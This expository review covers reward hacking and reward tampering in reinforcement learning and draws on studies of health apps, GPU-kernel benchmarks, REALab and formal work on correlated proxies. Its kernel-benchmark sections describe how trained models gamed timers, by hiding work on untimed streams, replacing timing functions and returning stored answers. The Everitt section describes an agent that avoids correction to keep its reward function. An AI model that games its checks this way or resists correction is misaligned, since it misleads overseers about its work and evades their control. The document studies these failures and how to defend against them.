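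As with early brushing in the Oralytics trial, random assignment meant that forgotten wristbands were more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. However, a suggestion could also remind someone to put the wristband back on, which would raise the count even if the person walked no further. A policy trained to increase the count could learn to send suggestions when the wristband is off. The phone count can be wrong in the same way, because the suggestion arrives on the phone and may prompt the person to pick it up.

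Transmission errors cause gaps too. In a trial of DIAMANTE, a health app that uses reinforcement learning, researchers followed 168 participants for 168 days each. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* reports that an average of 20 days of step data per person went missing, for example because the app was not open. The average in the control group was 26 days, but this difference may be due to chance because the figures varied widely between people, with standard deviations of more than 30 days. Even so, a message can prompt someone to open an app, so a policy that sends messages can affect how much of its own reward data arrives.

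Researchers handle such gaps differently. The Japanese evaluation left out days with zero steps. *Digital Peer Support to Increase Walking Among Older Adults* replaced daily counts below 1,000 steps with statistical estimates, since such low counts often reflect incomplete recording. This rule is sensible in a study that only observes people, but it would make a poor reward. Suppose someone usually walks 4,000 steps a day and the estimate for a missing day is close to that. A day of 900 steps would then count as about 4,000, while a day of 1,100 would count as 1,100. A policy could gain nearly 3,000 steps of reward by discouraging a short walk.

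Even an accurate sensor can miss part of an effect if the reward covers too little time. HeartSteps evaluated each walking suggestion by the steps recorded in the next 30 minutes. When Yu and Qian extended this window to 40 minutes, their estimate of the average effect of a suggestion rose by about an eighth. At 60 minutes, the estimate fell below the original and was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the extra time added more unrelated walking than walking prompted by the suggestion. A policy trained on the 30-minute step count would favour suggestions that people follow at once over those that lead to a longer walk in the evening.

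### Noise in a timer

Timers for computer programs rarely lose data, but they can be very noisy. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Their reward was the speedup, the run time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. Run times varied noticeably even for identical programs, and this noise made training unstable.

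They reduced it by giving each test its own GPU and running the reference and the new program in random order, because whichever runs second benefits from a warmed-up chip. They repeated this for 30 minutes per program, divided the results into seven groups and used the median of the seven averages. If the averages differed too much, they discarded the test. They also required any speedup greater than 3, or more than twice the previous record, to be reproduced within 10% on a second GPU.

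Training favours programs that benefit from this kind of noise, even though the policy doesn't cause it. If 100 programs were all exactly as fast as the reference and the timing error had a standard deviation of 5%, the best reading would typically show a speedup of about 12%. Repeated measurement shrinks this false gain, but a program that hides work from the timer will get the same false reading on a second GPU, so it passes the 10% check.

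In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve OpenAI's GPT-5 at writing GPU programs. They left out tasks whose reference program ran in less than a millisecond, because noise and the overhead of starting a program would dominate such short readings. The remaining readings were more reliable, but the model got no practice on programs that run this briefly.

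### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two places where an agent can interfere. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that updates this program. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program intact but feeds it false information. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. Function tampering breaks the measurement chain between reading and reward, while input tampering breaks it between quantity and reading.

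They analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's actions and its rewards. In simplified notation, the two cases are

- modifiable function: reward = R(state; θ)
- modifiable input: reading = O(state; φ), reward = R(reading)

Here θ stands for the settings of the reward function and φ for how the instrument responds to the world. The designer has in mind particular settings, θ*, and a range of φ within which the instrument works as intended.

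An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases the reward it receives. In the diagram, the event then lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. Three such paths are relevant here:

- intended work: action → state → reward
- function tampering: action → θ → reward
- input tampering: action → φ → reading → reward

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the total reward it receives, whichever causal path the reward comes through. A causal diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, because there can be no effect without a path, but it can't prove that an incentive is present. For example, if the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that an ordinary agent may have an incentive for each kind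 of tampering.

They illustrate both kinds with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designer wants only diamonds. In the first version, the agent can step on tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The values start the wrong way round, and the agent can visit a user to have them corrected. The best plan for an ordinary agent is to set both values to +1 and push everything into the goal area. In the second version, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in a camera's view of the goal area, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. The most rewarding plan is to fill the view with pictures and then go to the goal area.

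The second agent navigates with the same camera, so tampering with it would make navigation harder. Everitt and colleagues point out that this discourages input tampering, and that the disincentive disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate sensors. A program being timed usually lacks this disincentive, because it doesn't need the timer's readings to do its work.

One remedy for input tampering is a *history-based reward*, which depends on all the agent's earlier observations and actions as well as the latest reading. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid, it could reward the agent only for taking one step up, one step right and then stopping. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, this result has little practical use, because a designer who knew the right policy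 could program it directly. A weaker version is practical. For example, a test harness can make the reward depend on the action as well as the reading by inspecting a program's source code before accepting its run time.

A *belief-based reward* instead scores the agent's estimate of the state of the world. An agent that plans ahead needs a model to predict what it will observe, and the model keeps a summary of what the agent has seen. After the agent sticks a picture on the lens, a good model still represents the goal area as empty, because it predicts what the camera will show once the picture is gone. The agent therefore gets no reward for the fake diamond. This works only if the reward function interprets the summary correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. The agent must also have no reason to change its model, which Everitt and colleagues can guarantee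 only for agents that plan as if their current model will guide all their future actions.

Neither remedy prevents function tampering, because the original function can't penalise the agent once the agent has replaced it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should judge all future states by its current reward function. It then gains nothing directly from installing one that gives higher rewards. However, if the agent considers how a new function would change its later behaviour, it may protect the current one even from legitimate correction. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores this effect when it plans accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

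### A reward stored in movable blocks

Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, so tampering can't occur in them. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) presents a three-dimensional simulation without such a channel. The reward is stored as the distance, along one axis, between two blocks on the floor. At each step, a feedback program positions the second block relative to the first block's original position, and the agent then receives the distance as its reward. If the agent moves the second block, the reading is wrong until the program next sets that block. If the agent moves the first block, all later readings are wrong.

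In the test task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple is worth 10 and ends the round, but it is behind a door that the agent must unlock by standing on a sensor. Kumar and colleagues describe how agents behaved under three kinds of feedback.

The first agent used ordinary reinforcement learning, with the change in its score as the reward. It ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. Moving the blocks changed the reading by far more than an apple did.

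The second agent learned by imitation. The blocks encoded the action a skilled demonstrator would take, and the agent learned to copy it. This agent collected apples, though it scored somewhat lower than the demonstrator. In theory, it could have fixed the blocks in place to make the demonstrated action easier to predict, but it left them alone.

For the third agent, the blocks encoded advice about the long-term value of each action, and the agent chose the action with the highest advised value at each step. It gathered apples as intended until collecting an apple put it next to a block, and then it picked up the block. It had no incentive to cross the room to reach the blocks because it maximised the advice only one step at a time.

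The three agents had the same task and the same fragile instrument, so the differences between them must come from how each used its readings. The evidence is limited to one simple task, which made tampering easy and highly rewarding, and the results are descriptions of behaviour rather than rates. Kumar and colleagues can measure how far a stored value departs from the value the feedback program wrote, but they cannot separate active tampering from a failure to maintain the instrument in a principled way. An agent that accidentally bumps into a block also corrupts the reading.

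Engineers can often prevent tampering by keeping the instrument out of the agent's reach, for example by calculating a robot's reward on a computer in another room. This is harder when the agent writes programs, because the harness has to run them.

### Work that the timer did not cover

A GPU takes its work from queues called *streams* and can process several at once. KernelBench, the set of 250 programming tasks that Li and colleagues used, put a start marker on the main stream, ran the program, put an end marker on the same stream, and recorded the time between the markers as the run time. If a program moved its calculations to another stream, the main stream was nearly empty, and the GPU reached the end marker almost immediately. The calculations finished later, and the answer could still pass the correctness check.

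In the first version of the experiment, 82 of the 250 programs that the trained model produced (32.8%) used extra streams in this way. They brought the overall speedup to 18, although the calculations were no faster. Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this use of streams, so they changed the harness to make the main stream wait for the others before recording the end time. After this and other corrections, the average speedup in their final results was 3.12 and the median was 1.42.

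The timer correctly measured the main stream, and the programs had not altered it. Its designers had assumed that all the work would run there. That was reasonable for the ordinary programs on which they had presumably tested it, but training then rewarded any program that violated the assumption.

Li and colleagues also describe programs that returned an unfinished object in place of an answer and did the calculation only after the timer had stopped, when the correctness check compared the object with the reference. Others made the task smaller, for instance by processing fewer examples at once. Others stored an answer under the memory address of its input and returned it when the harness reused that address. The input had changed by then, so the stored answer should have failed the correctness check, but the check allowed small differences and a few of these programs passed.

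Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, count a wider range of exploits. Their benchmark, from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. Several language model agents tried to speed up each task's reference program over multiple rounds, and they could build on valid programs from the previous round. The harness and a language model that reviewed the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

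The table matches the four most common types to links in the measurement chain. In the table, the construct is a fast program that does the required calculation, and the measured quantity is the time the GPU needs to calculate an acceptable answer from new inputs.

| What the program did | Submissions | Link that failed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with reduced numerical precision | 259 (6.4%) | construct → quantity | The run time was real, but the standard for an acceptable answer did not ensure the required precision. |
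| Replaced the timing functions | 134 (3.3%) | quantity → reading, by tampering | The reported time no longer depended on the run time. |
| Ran work on untimed streams | 100 (2.5%) | quantity → reading, by limited coverage | The timer measured only the main stream. |
| Returned a stored answer | 67 (1.6%) | quantity → reading, by unrepresentative test conditions | The timing loop repeated the task, so the timer measured copying instead of calculation. |

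The other 29 submissions used rarer methods, such as moving work to a separate thread or skipping the calculation after the first successful check. Replacing a timing function is what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering, because the code that calculates the score still works but receives a false time. Neither team lists a type that involved changing the score calculation itself.

The most common type, lowering precision, is also the hardest to classify. It makes a program faster for its users too, and many AI calculations don't need full precision. Lin and colleagues accept it if the data types match and the answer stays within tight tolerances. Whether such a program is an exploit or a good optimisation depends on how much precision the designer wanted, which a timer can't measure.

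Some false readings may have been accidents. One submission recorded a sequence of GPU operations and replayed it during timing. A library it used was not set to use the stream being recorded, so the library's calculation ran once, produced the correct answer and was left out of the recording. Each replay then did nothing and took almost no time. This looks like an ordinary programming mistake, but a reward based on the timer would reinforce it just as strongly as deliberate deception.

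The two studies' figures for untimed streams, 32.8% and 2.5%, are not comparable. Li and colleagues counted one program per task from a model trained against a timer with a known gap, while Lin and colleagues counted all submissions to a harness with defences. Lin and colleagues' figures also include only the exploits those defences caught, so the true number could be higher.

Tehrani and colleagues list six exploits that their model used, and none interfered with the timer. The model was supposed to write new GPU code, but some programs called the existing library operation, copied its output with a trivial program of their own, or defined a new program and never ran it. The timer measured these programs correctly. The fault lay between construct and quantity, because a correct answer and a run time don't show who wrote the code that produced them. The reward for a correct program was

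reward = σ(speedup − 0.8)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A program exactly as fast as the standard compiler's version has a speedup of 1 and earns 0.55, more than half of the maximum. Calling an existing operation was therefore a safe way to get a good reward without touching the timer.

### A physical limit as a check on readings

A timer can't reveal its own blind spots, so a check has to come from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could complete each task, which they call its "speed of light":

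limit = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

A program must do the arithmetic and also move the data between memory and processor. Even if both happen at once, it can't finish before the slower of the two. One of their examples has to move 126 megabytes. At 8 terabytes per second, this takes about 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 0.06, so the limit is 0.06 milliseconds. (A task this short falls far below the threshold that Tehrani and colleagues set to avoid noise.)

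If the timer reports 0.02 milliseconds for this task, either the reading or the calculated limit is wrong. Lin and colleagues treat such a reading as a reason to audit. A second timer on the same stream would have shown the same spurious speedups in CUDA-L1, but the limit doesn't depend on the timer because it is calculated from the task and the chip's specifications.

However, the check works in only one direction. Lin and colleagues convert a run time T into a score using the limit L and the run time B of a baseline program:

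score = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L))

A program scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. Suppose that the limit L is 50 microseconds and the baseline B is 100. A program that takes 100 microseconds but hides 40 of them from the timer gets a reading of 60 and a score of 0.83. The reading is not flagged because it is above the limit. The slower a task's programs are when they hide no time, the more a false reading can understate the true time and still be physically possible.

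A program that doesn't cheat can also beat the limit, because the limit is calculated from the operations in the reference program and the dimensions of the data, but not the data's values. In one CUDA-L1 task, the reference multiplies a matrix by another that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The trained model wrote a program that skipped the multiplications by zero and ran 64 times faster. A limit based on the full multiplication could have made this legitimate speedup look impossible. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss gains from structured data.

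### Speedup and distance from the limit

The limit can also be used to test whether speedup is a good measure of program quality. If it were a good measure across tasks, programs with large speedups should be close to the limit. Lin and colleagues plotted speedup and closeness to the limit on logarithmic scales for every test case and found a correlation of only 0.10. A program could be ten times faster than the reference and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

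The reason is that speedup also depends on the quality of the reference program:

log(speedup) = log(reference time ÷ limit) − log(program time ÷ limit)

Some reference programs are much further from their limits than others, so a large speedup may only mean that the reference was poor. If all the references were equally far from their limits, the first term would be constant and the correlation would be −1. The differences between references add construct-irrelevant variance, which affects any comparison of results from different tasks.

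It affects training much less, at least in CUDA-L1. The training algorithm takes a group of programs for the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. All programs in the group have the same reference time, so it cancels out, and the standardised rewards would have been exactly the same if Li and colleagues had used the limit instead.

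The cancellation doesn't work for the reward that Tehrani and colleagues used, because the logistic curve flattens out, so the same improvement raises the reward by very different amounts on different tasks. Doubling a program's speed raises the reward from 0.55 to 0.77 if its speedup was 1. If its speedup was already 5 because the reference was slow, the reward rises only from 0.985 to nearly 1.

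Lin and colleagues defend their score by comparing it with the share of the possible improvement, from the reference time down to the limit, that a program achieves. Their score correlates with this share at 0.98, and speedup correlates with it at 0.81. The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison uses the reference as the baseline, so a program that achieves a share h scores 1 ÷ (2 − h). The correlation is high mostly because this curve is nearly straight, and any error in the timer or the limit would affect both measures. The 0.81 shows that speedup is a reasonable guide to improvement over the reference, though speedup gives little information about how much room for improvement remains.

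### What the defences cost honest programs

Every defence against false readings changes the conditions under which legitimate programs run. The harness in SOL-ExecBench forbids multiple streams, which prevents programs from hiding work in the extra streams but also prevents legitimate programs from using them to work in parallel. Lin and colleagues accept that some legitimate programs may therefore be unable to match their baseline, though they expect the loss to be small for the large calculations in language models. The correction in CUDA-L1 is less restrictive because it allows extra streams and counts the time they take, but it works only if the harness detects every stream.

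The harness also manages memory through PyTorch, a programming library. PyTorch may keep memory it is no longer using, which puts programs written without PyTorch at a disadvantage on tasks that fill more than half of the GPU's memory.

Other defences make the test less like normal use. The harness fixes the chip's clock speed to reduce noise, and clears the cache before each timed run so that programs can't benefit from the previous run. In a working AI model, the preceding operation may well have left useful data in the cache. A program that uses that data would be faster for its users but no faster in the test.

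Code review can also miss problems. Some submissions contained ready-made machine code disguised as text, which hid it from a reviewer reading the source. Lin and colleagues have a person inspect any program before it becomes a new baseline, but having a person check every reward in a training run would be far too slow.

In CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues also capped each reward at 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so that an undiscovered exploit could not dominate what the model learned. The cap applies equally to real breakthroughs, including the program that was 64 times faster because it skipped the multiplications by zero.

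## Why a valid proxy can stop being valid under optimisation

Designers validate a reward on behaviour sampled from the base policy, but training then favours behaviour that may have been rare or absent in that sample. The CUDA-L1 programs, for example, moved their calculations to untimed streams.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can answer a question in three ways, A, B and C. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that is strongest in answer C.

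| Answer | Share under the base policy | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the base policy, the reward correlates with quality at about 0.88, which would be excellent for a psychological test. But a policy that maximises the reward always gives answer C, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4. The designer might have missed the problem even with a larger or luckier sample. About two in three random samples of 20 answers contain no C, and in those samples the reward correlates perfectly with quality.

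### A standard that almost no proxy meets

The safest proxy would be one that could be optimised to any degree without lowering the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea by defining a proxy and a true reward as *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

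"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy gives a point for the attic only, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. At worst, the robot cleans one room instead of another of equal value.

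The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. On average, the first policy earns more proxy reward per day (0.6 points against 0.5) but cleans fewer rooms (0.6 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues proved that when every random policy is allowed, two rewards are hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow either the best policy or the worst. For any given policy, some weighting of the coin gives a mixture with the same true reward, and some weighting gives a mixture with the same proxy reward. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them earns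 more of one reward and less of the other than the given policy, so the pair is hackable. If they never differ, the two rewards rank every policy in the same order.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent reward hacking. But for any finite set of policies, such as a robot's two options of cleaning a room or not, there are unhackable proxies that differ nontrivially from the true reward.

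The definition is too strict for testing real instruments. Nearly every timer and step counter would fail it, and a timer with one obscure flaw would fail just as a random number generator would. The definition also counts pairs of policies that no training run would reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative, and suggest that future work look for proxies that are safe approximately, probably, or under limited optimisation.

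### Proxies that correlate with the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more usable definition of reward hacking, which uses the base policy to meet two requirements. The definition had to exclude rewards that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the exact opposite of the true reward, which has terrible results when optimised but is easy to recognise as a mistake. It also had to provide a threshold that separates reward hacking from a merely mediocre result.

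Their definition uses a policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of time the policy spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is the average of the rewards for all combinations, weighted by these shares. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that is optimal for it.

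The proxy can be very wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows without affecting its correlation with the true reward under that policy. This fits how designers work, since they usually choose what to measure with some typical behaviour in mind.

The threshold in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition excludes cases where the proxy improves and nothing else does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic search for better instructions to a language model. One change raised the share of explanations that passed an automatic judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. If precision was the goal, the system was no worse than before, so the definition would not count this as reward hacking, even though the improvement in the score was spurious.

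### How much of a proxy gain is real

The correlation also limits how badly optimisation can go wrong. To see how, standardise both rewards by subtracting their averages under the base policy and dividing by their standard deviations. The standardised proxy then splits into two parts, as in an ordinary regression:

proxy = r × true reward + e

Under the base policy, the residual e averages zero, has a variance of 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under a new policy its average can change. Averaging both sides over the new policy's behaviour and rearranging gives

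true gain = (proxy gain − average of e) ÷ r

The remaining task is to limit the average of e. Since e averages zero under the base policy, its average under the new one is the sum of e × (new occupancy − base occupancy) over all states and actions. Dividing the second factor by the square root of the base occupancy, and multiplying the first by the same amount, leaves the sum unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then applies, by which a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares:

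average of e ≤ √((1 − r²) × χ²)

Here χ² (*chi-squared*) is a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the sum of (new occupancy − base occupancy)² ÷ base occupancy. Putting this limit into the equation for the true gain produces Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

In this analysis, e corresponds to construct-irrelevant variance, though Laidlaw and colleagues don't use the language of validity theory. When r = 0.8, the true reward accounts for 64% of the proxy's variance under the base policy, and e accounts for the other 36%. Parts of the goal that the proxy omits also appear in e, with a negative sign. Suppose a designer values speed and readability equally, the two vary independently and by the same amount in the base policy's programs, and the proxy measures only speed. Then e is half the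 difference between speed and readability, so it rises when the policy makes programs faster or less readable.

Chi-squared is 2 for a policy that keeps only a third of what the base policy does, in the original proportions, and 5 for one that keeps a sixth. The table gives the guaranteed true gain for a proxy with r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. Such a gain requires χ² to be at least 1 because, by the same inequality, the proxy gain can't exceed √χ² standard deviations.

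| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee | Tighter guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.43 | −0.40 |

The last column comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They calculated the lowest true gain among all the true rewards that have the given correlation with the proxy:

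true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

Subtracting the squared proxy gain removes the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy accounts for. The tighter formula gives a stronger guarantee when the gain is safe, but both formulas reach zero at the same point, so they certify the same policies as safe.

In the example with three answers, always giving A has a proxy gain of 0.97 standard deviations and a χ² of 1.04, so the original formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.55. The actual gain is 1.00. Always giving C has a higher proxy gain, 1.25, but its χ² is 49 because the base policy gives that answer only 2% of the time. The guaranteed gain drops to −2.39, and the actual gain is −2.19. Liu and colleagues' formula gives exactly −2.19, so in this case the true reward falls as far as the correlation allows.

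The guarantee usually fails early as selection becomes stricter. If the proxy reward is normally distributed under the base policy and r is 0.8, keeping the best-scoring sixth of behaviour is certain to raise the average true reward, but keeping the best-scoring tenth is not. If the true and proxy rewards were jointly normal, keeping the best tenth would raise the average true reward by 1.4 standard deviations. The formula can't guarantee a gain there because it also covers much less favourable relationships, including ones where the highest scores all come from exploits.

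### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Because the guarantee falls as χ² rises, Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximise

average proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. With this penalty, always giving A beats always giving C in the example above. The base policy itself scores zero on the guarantee, so a policy that truly maximises it can't end up worse than the base policy.

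Nobody can calculate χ² directly in a complex environment, so the training method, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization*, estimates it with a second neural network. This network learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The higher the probability it assigns to a state and action having come from the new policy, the more the method subtracts from the reward for that state and action.

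Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs usually compares how likely the two policies are to choose each action in a given state, not how often they reach that state. It also usually replaces χ² with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. If a behaviour becomes a thousand times as likely, it contributes about 7 to that average, compared with about 1,000 for χ².

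Comparing only the actions of two policies can miss a gradual drift in the states they reach. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than usual at every step chooses nearly normal actions, but the patient's blood glucose may eventually leave the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a large family based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Comparing states as well as actions adds nothing for a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, because its response doesn't affect which states it reaches.

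### Traffic, insulin, lockdowns and tomatoes

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition and the penalty in five environments. In one, a traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from an on-ramp. A learned policy controls a few of them, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys, while the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The base policy imitates human driving.

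Speed is a sensible proxy for human drivers, since faster traffic usually gets everyone home sooner. But the policy trained on speed alone stopped its car on the ramp indefinitely. Suppose 30 cars are on the motorway at 15 metres per second and five are on the ramp at 10, so the average speed is 14.3. If a stopped car blocks the ramp, the motorway cars no longer have to make room and may reach 20 metres per second. The average rises to 17.1, although the five cars on the ramp are stationary and will never arrive. A speed sensor in every car would have given accurate readings throughout. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data on their driving could not have revealed the problem.

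The glucose environment simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, and the policy gives them insulin. The true reward is a standard measure of risk to their health, but the proxy prioritises the cost of the insulin. The base policy imitates an existing automatic controller. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown. The proxy covers infections and the severity of restrictions but omits political cost, which the true reward weights as heavily as infections. The base policy imitates strategies that governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic and some that researchers wrote by hand.

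In the tomato-watering world, a robot moves around a small grid and is meant to keep the tomatoes watered. One square holds a sprinkler, and a robot standing there sees every tomato as watered. On that square, the proxy measures the right quantity incorrectly, whereas in the other three simulations it measures or weights the wrong things. The base policy waters well but takes a random action 10% of the time.

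In the fifth environment, a language model trains on rewards from a small preference model, and a larger preference model stands in for the true reward.

The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in all five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
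|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

Reward hacking occurred in all five cases when there was no penalty, leaving each policy worse than its base policy, but the best penalty produced an improvement over the base policy every time. Penalising occupancy worked better than penalising action probabilities in all four simulations. χ² penalties usually did at least as well as KL penalties, though a KL penalty on occupancy gave the best result in the pandemic simulation. In the glucose environment, the best penalty on action probabilities scored −73.4, slightly worse than no training.

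The tomato policy trained on the true reward scored lower than the best policy trained on the proxy, so that column shows what the training algorithm could achieve and is not a strict upper limit. Laidlaw and colleagues left the last cell empty because, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit the larger preference model too.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Calculating r requires the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalties and reported the one with the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could choose a penalty this way in practice.

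In the traffic simulation, the true reward depended heavily on the choice of λ. The best χ² penalty, λ = 0.00004, produced a true reward of −1.15 thousand and corresponds, by the formula for λ, to assuming a correlation of 0.98. A penalty five times as strong, which corresponds to assuming a correlation of zero, still produced −1.85 thousand, better than the base policy. A penalty a quarter as strong as the best one, which corresponds to assuming 0.999, produced −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty. Overestimating the correlation slightly would therefore have led to a policy that blocked the ramp, whereas underestimating it would have lost some improvement.

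Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of behaviour that people have labelled with the true reward, and using the lower end of the confidence interval. With 100 independent labels and an estimate of 0.8, the lower end is about 0.72. Using this value allows for sampling error, but the sample can still miss rare behaviour such as answer C.

They also trained policies to maximise their own tighter guarantee, assuming a correlation r of between 0.1 and 0.9. In the traffic simulation, seven of the nine resulting policies earned less true reward than the base policy. The theory rules out such a loss when the assumed correlation is no higher than the real one. The failure at r = 0.1 therefore probably came from the training, for example because the second network misestimated how unusual some behaviour was.

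Some evidence supports that explanation. The guarantee applies only if the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original method occasionally did things the base policy never does, because the second network had received too little training. When they reran the original method in the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward rose from −12.01 to −10.61 while the true reward fell from −12.01 to −12.84, so the policy was hacking its reward despite the penalty. Training the second network more raised the true reward to −11.06 in that simulation but lowered the true reward in the traffic and tomato simulations.

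A failed guarantee also doesn't mean that the policy is bad. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee. Distance from the base policy is also an unreliable way to compare risks. Wahi points out that a distant policy may behave in ways that the proxy scores correctly, while a small change can make an exploit close to the base policy more common. In the example with three answers, raising the share of C from 2% to 10%, at the expense of A and B equally, gives a χ² of only 0.33, but it raises the average reward while lowering average quality from 0.74 to 0.72. Always giving A has a χ² of 1.04 and raises quality to 0.9.

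Staying near the base policy can also rule out the best solutions. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the best penalties achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, compared with 21% in the pandemic simulation. A good pandemic strategy may have been quite unlike anything governments had tried, and the penalty discourages unfamiliar strategies whether they are good or exploit the proxy.

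### When optimisation becomes catastrophic

All these losses are relative to a base policy in a simulation. Theorists have also asked when optimising a proxy could make the result arbitrarily bad or useless.

Whether a proxy stays valid under optimisation can depend on how its errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied policies with a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare, weakening the penalty allows the true reward to rise without limit in their model. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the base policy.

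The KL penalty fails when the reward error has a heavy tail, because the penalty stays small when a policy produces rare answers with enormous scores. Suppose one answer in 10¹⁵ is overrated by a million points. A policy that gives such an answer once in 10,000 times raises its average reward by 100 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.002. Its χ² divergence is about ten million, so a penalty on √χ² would discourage this policy far more strongly.

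Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of existing preference models looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ. Timers seem likely to have heavy-tailed errors, since a program that hides almost all its work from the timer can get an enormous measured speedup.

The result also depends on the method of optimisation. A common alternative to training is to draw n answers from the base policy and keep the one with the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for rewards with moderately heavy tails, this score grows no faster than a power of log n. This method avoids the severe form of the problem because it can only pick exploits that the base policy produces.

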